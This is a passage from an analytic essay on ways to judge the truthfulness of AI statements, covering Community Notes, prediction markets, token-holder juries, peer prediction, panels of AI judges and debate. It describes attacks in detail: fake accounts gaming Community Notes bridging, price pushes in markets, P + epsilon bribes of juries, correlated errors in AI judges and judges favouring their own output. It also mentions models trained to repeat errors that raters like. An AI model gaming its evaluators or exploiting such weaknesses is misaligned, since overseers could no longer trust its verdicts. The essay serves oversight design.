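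They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect plots each rater's position on a horizontal axis and their rating (less μ and i_u) on a vertical one, then draws the best straight line through the points. The slope is f_n, and the line's height at position zero is i_n. Suppose that all the existing raters sit near −0.5 and rated the note 1, so with μ = 0.5 their points are at a height of 0.5. The line is almost flat. An extreme rater at −1 then votes 0, which adds a point at a height of −0.5. Without penalties, the new line climbs from (−1, −0.5) through (−0.5, 0.5) and reaches 1.5 at the centre. The extreme rater's dislike has made the line steeper, which raises the predicted ratings for everyone on the other side of the cluster. This happens only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new one is further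 out on that side.

The cost of an attack on a single note is

C = c_m + n_v·n_a·c_a + n_v·c_v

where c_m is the cost of training the prediction model, n_v the number of ratings needed, n_a the number of accounts needed per rating, c_a the cost of an account and c_v the cost of casting a rating. Training is practically free because X publishes its code and ratings. An account needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month, and a rating takes ten seconds, or about $0.05 at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost $0 + $30 + $0.50 = $30.50. Paying for the 100 practice ratings that each simulated account cast would add about $50. The accounts must also be six months old, so the attacker needs patience more than money.

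That estimate applies only to the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. With the last rule, the extreme-rater trick would not work on its own, but the rule would do little to stop a group of accounts that already has members on both sides. An approved note also becomes more visible, so honest raters may see it and vote it down.

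Selvam and colleagues considered further defences. Hiding the data would make the attack harder to plan, but would also stop outsiders from auditing the system. Stricter identity checks would keep out honest contributors. Measuring viewpoints on more scales could lead the algorithm to reward agreement between people who differ in their taste in jokes. The researchers preferred random sampling, and X has adopted a form of it. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates the score from those ratings alone, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the overall score. As in the Gujarat pollution trial, the party being judged can no longer choose its judges. If X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost of an attack to about $3,000 a note.

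A hat company might still pay $3,000 to remove a damaging verdict. It is unclear whether the attack would succeed, because Selvam and colleagues simulated it only on the core algorithm, without the full set of safeguards. Four of the seven researchers also work on Community Notes for xAI. They deserve credit for publishing a weakness in their own product, but an outside team should test the complete system.

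### A veto for each camp

Bridging prevents a majority from publishing a note on its own, but it also lets either camp block one. Removing a good note can be easier than publishing a bad one, and it doesn't require fake accounts. In the two-camp example, the doctored-photograph note has an intercept of 0.5 because both camps rate it 1. If a share p of one camp changes its rating to 0, the intercept becomes 0.5 − p/2. It drops below 0.40 once more than a fifth of that camp has switched, even if the other camp is far larger and unanimous.

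Some people already try to use this power to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine. The note was rated helpful within about three hours. The account behind the story then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the reversal, but the arithmetic shows that a determined minority could.

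### What the owner can change

All these calculations assume fixed rules, but X can change them. It sets the threshold and the penalties, chooses which scoring model applies in each region, and decides who may contribute. In July 2026 Musk announced that X would send a direct message to anyone who had interacted with a post that a note later corrected. That would make corrections harder to miss, but he had equal power to reduce their visibility.

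The main feed also affects ratings, because contributors rate many of the notes they happen to come across. In October 2026 Musk described changes that would make X's recommendation system predict how long people spend reading posts (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*). Any change to the feed alters who sees a note, and so who rates it, though nothing suggests that Musk meant to influence Community Notes.

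X's openness partly limits this power. The company publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores and notice a change of threshold. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, Musk complained that governments and the traditional media were gaming the system and promised to fix it. Anyone could then have searched the code for a fix that favoured him, but they couldn't have made him keep publishing the code.

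The volunteers have some leverage, since the system stops if they leave. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), researchers know little about why they stay when a private company owns the platform and most notes never appear. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* found that writers whose first note just passed the threshold were 5% more likely to write another than those who just missed it. The share of notes shown fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, so fewer writers got that encouragement.

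Using Community Notes to judge AI systems would create a more obvious conflict of interest, because the team that runs it belongs to xAI, which also makes Grok.

### AI systems as note writers

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI accounts write notes, which human volunteers rate in the usual way. R Street Institute, an American think tank, compared the AI accounts with human writers up to March 2026.

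| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| Notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes approved, among those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

Just 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed a larger share of their notes than of human ones, even on politics, where the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. Raters liked the AI notes' directness, sources and neutral tone, and their most common criticism was that a note wasn't needed. But the AI accounts and the human writers chose different posts to correct, so the table doesn't show that an AI system would write a better note on the same post. Software can draft a note in seconds, but AI notes got verdicts hardly any sooner than human ones, because both kinds depend on the same human raters.

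AI writers also increase the dependence on professional journalists and fact-checkers. They heavily cite outlets such as Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact, while people often link to other posts on X. If AI-written notes displace human ones, more of the corrections will rely on the same few sources and repeat their errors.

Another risk is that a system trained to write notes that both camps will approve could learn which falsehoods both are willing to believe. X publishes millions of ratings that a developer can use for this training. The system would also learn to write clearly and cite sources, since raters reward both.

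### Notes on the whole internet

In a sketch called "community notes for everything", Forethought proposes extending the idea to any web page. A reader who came across a questionable claim would see a small card with context and links. AI systems would write the cards, and other AI systems would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each one helpful. A card could therefore appear before anyone had rated it, which would remove most of the delay. Readers' actual reactions would be used to keep the predictions accurate.

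Forethought roughly estimates the cost at $0.01 to $0.10 for a tweet-length text, which is trivial for a page with thousands of readers. It is harder to get people to install such a tool and to trust good versions of it over distorted ones.

The predictions would also depend on where the content appears, and so on who is likely to read it. This is sensible for writing cards that readers will accept, but worrying for truth, because most readers of a partisan site may belong to one camp. A card that they all find helpful has not shown agreement between opposed camps, and the same false claim could carry a correction on one site and none on another. To avoid this, the system would have to draw its consensus from a wider population than the page's own readers, who might then find the cards less helpful.

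### Judging private conversations with AI

Community Notes works on public posts that many people see. X users can request a note on a post, and once enough have done so, the best-rated writers get an alert (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues study this feature in *Request a Note*). An AI system's answer has one reader, who may not notice an error. A bridging system for AI would therefore have to start by collecting answers. Users could submit suspicious ones and developers could supply random samples. Software could then remove personal details and group answers that make the same claim.

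AI systems would produce far too many false answers for volunteers to rate a correction to each one. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily answers contained a falsehood worth correcting, and each correction took the 304 ratings that an AI-written note now needs, raters would have to cast 760 million ratings a day. Community Notes volunteers cast about 35 million in the seven months that R Street studied. Software screening would also be expensive. Forethought's estimate assumes that many readers share the cost, but checking 2.5 billion separate answers at $0.01 each would cost $25 million a day. Bridging could realistically cover only claims that AI systems repeat to very many people.

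Raters would also need a different question, because "Is this note helpful?" doesn't establish whether a statement was a negligent falsehood. They would have to see the evidence available when the statement was made and judge the statement against it. The mechanism should assign raters at random from the start, since self-selection made the $30 attack possible. It would also need to find the relevant camps for each subject. Political orientation may be the right divide for a claim about taxes, but agreement between surgeons and physiotherapists would make more sense for a claim about back surgery.

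The system also needs a rule for when the camps disagree. On X, the note stays hidden, as about nine in ten do, and the post stays up without it. For an AI system, the caveat rule from Evans and colleagues would be a better default than silence. But if each camp had a veto, a fifth of one camp could force every chatbot to hedge about whether vaccines work.

These ratings are most dangerous when they influence training. If developers earned certificates for their systems through bridging, they would train the systems to win approval from both camps, and the easiest way to do that is to avoid facts that either camp dislikes and repeat errors that both like. It would be safer to keep the ratings out of training and use them only to identify claims uncontroversial enough for a quick verdict. People who examine the evidence would then recheck a random sample of those claims.

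## Markets and paid juries

Volunteers on Community Notes lose no money when they approve a false note. Prediction markets make mistakes expensive. Traders buy shares that pay out if a claim turns out to be true, so the share price is a rough estimate of the claim's probability, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting it. Nobody has to check the traders' credentials or politics, because a biased trader loses money to an informed one. Past studies found that market prices predict events at least as well as expert polls, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

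Shares in a prediction market can pay out only after someone decides whether the claim was true. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, anonymous token holders can make that decision, and they earn money by voting with the majority.

### What a false price costs

The economist Robin Hanson designed a standard way to run such a market, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program called a market maker is always ready to trade, and sets its prices from the number of shares it has sold:

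C(q) = b ln Σ exp(q_i/b)

- q_i is the number of shares sold in outcome i. Each pays $1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise.
- C(q) works like a meter. A trader pays the difference between its reading after the purchase and its reading before.
- b sets the market's depth. A larger b means that it takes more money to move the price.

The price of the next share in outcome i is exp(q_i/b) ÷ Σ exp(q_j/b), so the prices of all the outcomes add up to $1.

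Suppose traders in a market with b = 100 are betting on whether a laboratory will confirm the hat company's ultraviolet claim. Nobody has traded yet, so "yes" and "no" both cost $0.50 and the meter reads 100 ln 2, or about $69. The company wants the public to see a price of $0.90 for "yes". It has to buy 100 ln 9, or about 220, "yes" shares, which takes the meter to 100 ln 10, or about $230. The company pays the difference, about $161. If the true chance is 0.5, its shares are worth about $110 on average, so its expected loss is about $51.

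A trader who knows the true chance can now buy 220 "no" shares for $59. These are also worth $110 on average, so the trader expects to gain the $51 that the company expects to lose. The trade returns the price to $0.50, and the company must spend another $161 to push it up again, with another expected loss of $51. The company would lose more on a bigger lie. If the true chance were only 0.1, the first push would lose it $139 on average.

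These sums grow in proportion to b, and so does the market maker's maximum loss, which the sponsor covers. That loss is b ln 2, or $69 here. To make one push cost the company $51,000 on average, the sponsor would have to risk about $69,000. The false price lasts only until someone corrects it or the laboratory reports, and whether the push is worth the money depends on how people use the price in the meantime. If the price decided whether the company had to pay a million-dollar fine, the push would be worth losing $51.

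### Experiments on manipulation

The theory assumes that informed traders notice a false price and have the money to correct it. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found that traders with an incentive to distort prices didn't make them less accurate, because other traders allowed for the bias. But in a later laboratory experiment, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter showed that well-funded manipulators who didn't care about profit could ruin a market's forecasts.

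In a field experiment, Colin Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Politicians have also bet on themselves to look like winners, but those cases don't show how well the tactic works because nobody knows what the prices would otherwise have been.

Rasooly and Rozzi solved that problem by randomising. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where users at the time traded in a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets therefore started at about 10 points, then shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

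Those pushes cost no more than about $2 each, because the researchers left out any market that would have cost more to move. They repeated the test on 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of $15.72 to move each price by 4 points. Prices seemed to recover faster there, but the gap was still visible after six days.

In the main experiment, markets with an above-median number of traders reversed 33% of the manipulated price change within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi explain this by saying that traders partly learn from the price itself. Someone with no other estimate to consult may take a manipulated price as a sign that other traders have information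 they lack.

This is a problem for a market in chatbot statements. The average market in the experiment had 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet. A question about one hat would probably attract fewer traders, and no other site would carry it.

Even popular platforms can have thin markets. AC Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that 1% of the wallets on Polymarket's international site accounted for 68% of trading on the congressional races. High volume isn't reliable evidence of depth. Polymarket's market on Ethiopia's next prime minister recorded over $285 million in trades, but an analysis firm estimated that about $284 million came from pairs of accounts trading with each other, according to ReadWrite's *Polymarket Election Markets*.

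### Someone still has to state the truth

A trader who can influence how a market resolves doesn't need to fool other traders, and can profit from a false result instead of losing money on it. Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin used to settle on a single price reading. Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* describes a study of about two months of these contracts. The study found unusually large Bitcoin orders on the Binance exchange in the last seconds before some readings. The researchers identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the periods they classed as probably manipulated. They couldn't prove intent, or show that the people who placed the orders also held the winning bets. In August 2026 Polymarket switched to average prices over 30 or 60 seconds, which are harder to move.

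Most claims can't be checked against a price feed, so someone must read the evidence and decide whether the claim is true. Polymarket mainly uses UMA, a system whose voters hold a crypto token of the same name. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes UMA's process in four steps.

1. A proposer states the outcome and puts down a bond.
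2. Anyone can dispute the proposal during a set period of between two hours and two days.
3. If nobody does, the proposal stands. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals.
4. Otherwise UMA's token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Votes count in proportion to the tokens staked, and those who vote against the final result lose some of their tokens.

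Kleros, another blockchain court, draws its jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, with better odds for larger stakes. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and take tokens from those who don't. The losing side can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

Both systems reward agreement because they have no independent record of the truth. Their designers hope that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. A juror who expects the others to read the laboratory report and vote honestly has an incentive to do the same, but a juror who expects them to vote for a falsehood has an incentive to vote for it too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large token holders have visibly backed the wrong answer.

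### A bribe that costs nothing

The computer scientist Andrew Miller found a more serious flaw in paying for agreement, which Vitalik Buterin explained in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which UMA runs.

Suppose each juror earns P = $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The hat claim is false, but the company wants a verdict of "true". It promises every juror who votes "true" a payment of P + ε, say $11, if the majority votes "false", and nothing if the majority votes "true".

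| | You vote "false" | You vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, most others vote "false" | $10 | $0 |
| No bribe, most others vote "true" | $0 | $10 |
| Bribe, most others vote "false" | $10 | $11 |
| Bribe, most others vote "true" | $0 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting "true" pay better, however the other jurors vote. A juror who is sure the company will fail should still vote "true" and collect the $11. If every juror reasons this way, the majority votes "true" and the company owes nothing. The company only needs jurors to believe its promise, which it can write into a contract that pays automatically.

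Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because jurors later reveal their votes and the contract can pay them then. Random selection doesn't prevent it either, because the company can make the offer to whoever is drawn.

The simplest defence Buterin considers is to require deposits. If jurors in the minority lose a $1,000 deposit, the bribe must cover that loss too, so the company has to promise each juror $1,011 instead of $11. With 1,000 jurors, it must convince them that it can pay about $1 million, rather than the $11,000 needed without deposits. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but fewer attackers can make a believable promise. In a refinement Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, the minority loses more of its deposit the closer the vote is.

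Another defence lets each round of voting decide who deserved payment in the previous round, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. But if jurors expect the attacker to buy even one distant round, they have a reason to go along with the attack in all the rounds before it. A plan by jurors to cheat the company offering the bribe fails too. If they arranged for 51% to vote "false" and 49% to vote "true", the correct verdict of "false" would win and the company would have to pay the 49%, but each juror in the 51% would earn more by switching sides.

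As a last resort, token holders in Augur, an early blockchain prediction market, can split it into rival versions that record different answers. If traders abandon the version with the false answer, its tokens should become worthless. This punishes liars without relying on the vote, but only if traders recognise the truth and care enough to move.

Spreading the votes among more people doesn't necessarily make a jury harder to bribe. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies bribes to the miners who maintain a blockchain. A small miner's choice hardly affects whether an attack succeeds, and other people bear most of the damage if it does, so small miners can be cheap to bribe. The same should be true of small token holders on a jury. If a scandal wrecked the token's price, someone who owned a millionth of the tokens would lose far less than someone who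 owned a tenth, so a smaller bribe would cover the loss.

The bribery contracts are practical to build. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) includes working code for several contracts that bribe the people who validate transactions on Ethereum, although it doesn't test them on juries. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough miners are honest to make an attacker doubt that the bribe would work. A jury could survive for the same reason. Paying jurors a fixed fee and checking their work some other way would be safer, because the P + ε attack relies on the reward for agreement.

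### Polymarket's disputed rulings

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. It resolved to "yes" on 25 March, though the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeated a claim that one person had cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds (Malwa, CoinDesk, 2025).

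It isn't clear that this was fraud. CoinDesk's report *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* found that nobody seemed to have made much money from the ruling, and some of UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. Large holders may have misread the question and smaller ones may have followed them to avoid a penalty, which would have produced a wrong verdict without any bribery.

If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote, voters cast about 20 million. A newcomer trying to buy a verdict outright would need about 37 million more to reach the 65% that UMA requires. These would cost roughly $93 million at $2.50 each, the price in an undated estimate by Definalist, *outcome of the polymarket is determined by the votes of UMA voters*, and such a large purchase would drive the price up. Winning over existing holders would be much easier. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled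 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled over 65%.

A much larger dispute followed in the summer, over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. According to Bankless, outlets including the BBC, PBS and *The New York Times* called it a suit. Others disagreed because he had no tie and the pieces didn't match. Someone challenged a proposal to resolve the market to "yes", and token holders eventually settled on "no".

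Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three rounds of voting on the Zelenskyy suit market, in which "yes" never got more than 7.3%. The market closed on 8 July with $242 million in total trades. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that losing bettors said large token holders had rigged the outcome and that the press coverage amounted to a "credible reporting consensus".

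The voters had a decent argument that "no" was consistent with their ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. But they also had a financial reason to match one another, so a majority of over 90% is little indication of how many judged the evidence for themselves. The traders seem to have understood this. Despite the headlines, "yes" never rose above $0.20 in the final stretch, because traders were betting on what UMA's voters would probably decide. When a jury makes the final decision, traders try to predict its ruling, and if the jury has made a mistake before, the safest prediction can be that it will repeat it.

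UMA's defenders point out that bad verdicts would drive customers away and reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. Most rulings do look reasonable. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five AI models with web access on 259 disputed markets that UMA had already settled. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.6% of them. That is reassuring about ordinary disputes, but the study couldn't show who was right when they disagreed, and anyone bribing the jury would do so over a few valuable cases.

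Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The most accurate model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events, not unclear wording. But the models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity, and the dispute over the suit depended on the meaning of one word.

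### More disputes, and a voter with a stake

In August 2025, UMA began accepting Polymarket proposals only from an approved list of experienced proposers. That should reduce careless proposals, but token holders still voted on disputes.

The disputes have continued. In December 2025, a $59 million market on whether Polymarket would launch its own American platform that year went to a vote because traders disagreed about whether a limited release to testers counted (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*). In June 2026, the dispute was about the word "permanent". The United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement, but a $345 million market required a permanent end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

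*Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Finance Magnates, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had already gone to arbitration in 2026, more than in all of 2025. It also describes a voter known as "Scout", who sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of many token holders. UMA.rocks removed him after allegations of manipulation. He admitted that he regularly ruled on markets he had bet on.

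Scout denied wrongdoing and said in his defence that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, according to *Strange Judges* (2026). He has a point about effort, but a bet rewards its holder for a favourable ruling whether or not it is correct. UMA.rocks had about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, so a committee member with a large bet could affect the result of a close one.

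Polymarket is rebuilding its software so that it can resolve markets through UMA, the data provider Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for new markets to switch. Polymarket could then resolve markets on sports scores and prices without the token vote, but someone would still have to judge markets about suits and peace deals.

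### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Some questions never get a ruling that everyone accepts, or get one decades too late. Several designs are meant to reward honest answers to such questions by comparing people's reports with one another. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each person according to how well their report helps predict someone else's.

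In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. People score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents say that the hat claim is false, but the average prediction was 25%. Each of them scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The 60% who say that it is true score ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, because people expected 75%. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Each person therefore expects others to underestimate how common that person's sincere opinion is.

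In a self-resolving market, the final forecast takes the place of the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a version in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market may end at random. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

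where p is the previous trader's forecast, q is the trader's own and r is the final one. If b = 100 and a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 before it ends at 0.9, the trader earns about $33. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, because both logarithms are then zero. The flat fee is there because a trader shortly before the end could profit by misleading the final one. Earlier traders have less scope for this, since the final trader also learns from everyone in between.

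Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. The proof requires enough traders who start from the same assumptions, reason perfectly and hold separate pieces of evidence.

But honesty isn't the only stable outcome. Suppose all the traders reverse their forecasts, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. The trader in the example now moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2, and the final forecast is 0.1. The two terms of the formula swap places, and the payment is still $33. The formula contains only forecasts, so it can't distinguish a group that tells the truth from one that reverses it. Bayesian truth serum and ordinary peer prediction have the same weakness, because they calculate every payment from the reports alone.

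Srinivasan and colleagues consider such reversals less plausible than honesty, and they are probably right about anonymous strangers judging hats. But on a political claim, members of a faction wouldn't need a secret agreement, because they already know which answer the others will give. Honest traders can also all be wrong. If they have all read the same misleading brochure, they don't hold separate evidence, and the market will pay them for agreeing on the brochure's mistake. These mechanisms can at best reward honesty, which is not enough for a truthfulness standard.

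An ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares it to a bubble, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. The survey discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of outcomes on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their accuracy is no evidence that paying out on closing prices works. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the wider experimental evidence on paying people based on how their answers compare with their peers' as limited and mixed.

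### A market in a sample of AI statements

A market could work alongside a small panel of investigators for claims that the panel can settle within weeks. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 AI statements at random each month and removes the personal details. It opens a market on each with the question "Would a full investigation find this to be a negligent falsehood?" After trading closes, it picks 50 at random and investigates them. Those 50 markets pay out according to the findings, and traders in the other 950 get their money back.

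Since only one market in 20 pays out, the rewards have to be 20 times larger to justify the same effort. Raising b from $100 to $2,000 does this. If every market opens at $0.50, the market maker can then lose at most $1,386 on each of the 50 that pay out, or about $69,000 in total. If a full investigation costs $2,000, investigating all 50 adds $100,000. The total is about $169,000 a month, or $2 million a year, plus staff and software.

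An industry body could afford that, and the average price would give an early estimate of how often the sampled systems state negligent falsehoods. At $169 per statement, though, the market could cover only a sample. AI forecasters might do most of the trading cheaply, but the investigations would still need people and evidence.

The larger b would not raise the expected cost of a false price. Suppose the hat company pushes the price of "negligent" from $0.50 down to $0.10 when the true chance is 0.5. It has to put up about $3,200, and it loses an average of $1,022 if its statement is one of the 50 drawn. The chance of that is only 5%, so the expected loss is still $51. The evaluator therefore shouldn't fine anyone or award a certificate based on a price. It could use high prices to pick some extra statements to investigate, while keeping the random draw so that no company could buy its way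 out of scrutiny.

The investigators would be the obvious people to corrupt. They should earn a fixed fee, because paying for agreement invites the P + ε bribe. They also shouldn't be allowed to bet on their own cases as Scout did. A second team could recheck some of their findings, as in the Gujarat trial, and outsiders could read every case if there were only 50 a month. This would work well for claims about hats and insurance policies. But if the sample included a claim that minimum wages raise unemployment, traders would try to guess the panel's politics, much as they tried to guess how UMA's voters would define a suit.

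## AI systems as judges of AI systems

A small panel of people can investigate perhaps 50 AI statements a month in depth, while ChatGPT alone answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At one minute per answer, checking them all would take more than five million people working eight hours a day. Only software could read that much, and software that can judge claims in ordinary language is itself an AI system.

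The evaluator's knowledge also has to keep up with that of the systems it judges. As AI systems improve, fewer people will be able to keep up on technical subjects, but a judge built from a comparable model might.

AI judges can also be easier to audit than committees. Anyone with a copy of an AI judge can rerun a case thousands of times with the parties' names swapped and publish the results, which is impossible with a committee because its members remember the case. But the model, instructions and evidence must otherwise stay the same every time. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, shows how much verdicts can vary when they don't. Testers asked Mistral Large, a model with web search, eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Its answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

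### A panel of models from different developers

A panel could judge the hat seller's ultraviolet claim in five steps.

1. The evaluator assembles a file with the statement, the conversation around it and the evidence available at the time. It removes the names of the company and the model.
2. Five models read the file separately. They come from five developers, none of which built the hat seller.
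3. Each model scores the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and cites the passages it relied on.
4. The middle score becomes the verdict. If the scores are far apart, human investigators take the case.
5. The investigators also recheck a random sample of cases in which the models agreed.

Suppose five models score a claim 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The verdict is the median, 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the fifth model's owner had configured that model to approve the claim. An owner who can rewrite one chatbot's answers overnight, as Grok's owner did, controls only one of the five scores.

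This protection is much weaker against unintentional errors, because models from different developers tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so using better models may make a panel less diverse.

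The 60% figure doesn't account for how often two models get the same question wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that does. Suppose two models each get 10 questions wrong. Six of those questions are the same for both models, and on four of the six they give the same wrong answer. Kim's measure divides four by six, which gives 67%. The newer measure divides four by the 14 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 29%. In a two-model panel, this is the share of mistakes that disagreement would not reveal.

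Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Models' confidence doesn't reveal shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which all four models got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and models from different developers tended to be confident in the errors they shared. The fifth step is essential because models can share errors and be confident in them.

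Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A certifier with an outdated judge would therefore underrate a more capable new system.

### Judges that favour their own work

The panel leaves out the developer's own model because many models overrate what they have written. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of difficult requests, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, every model favoured its own output. Some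 also favoured other models from the same family, and nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models had positive bias scores.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) deals with this by taking reference verdicts from uninvolved models and counting only the preferences that conflict with them. This is reasonable, though the reference models may share errors too. The paper also describes earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can recognise their own writing and that those better at it show more bias. Removing model names from the answers is therefore not enough to prevent the bias. Anthropic took a sensible precaution by having a rival's model regrade Anthropic's own bias test.

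### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

1. Two copies of a strong model receive the same file. One must argue that the ultraviolet claim is accurate, and the other that it is false.
2. Both write an opening argument, read the other's and reply, for a fixed number of rounds.
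3. A human or a weaker model reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. If the developer is using debate for training, the winner receives a reward.

The first debater might cite a laboratory report that the hat blocks 98% of ultraviolet light. The second replies that the laboratory measured only UVB. The judge can settle this by finding the right line in the report, without understanding optics. Debate depends on the hope that exposing a lie is usually easier than defending one.

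The latest results for human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to pick the true statement from a pair on an unfamiliar scientific subject, and made sure that about half began with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% before they read a debate to 58% afterwards. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned statement, true or false, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and its members still chose wrongly 42% of the time.

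An evaluator could get more accurate verdicts from the same judges by combining their votes. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Individual judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so the evaluator could accept confident verdicts provisionally and send the rest to investigators.

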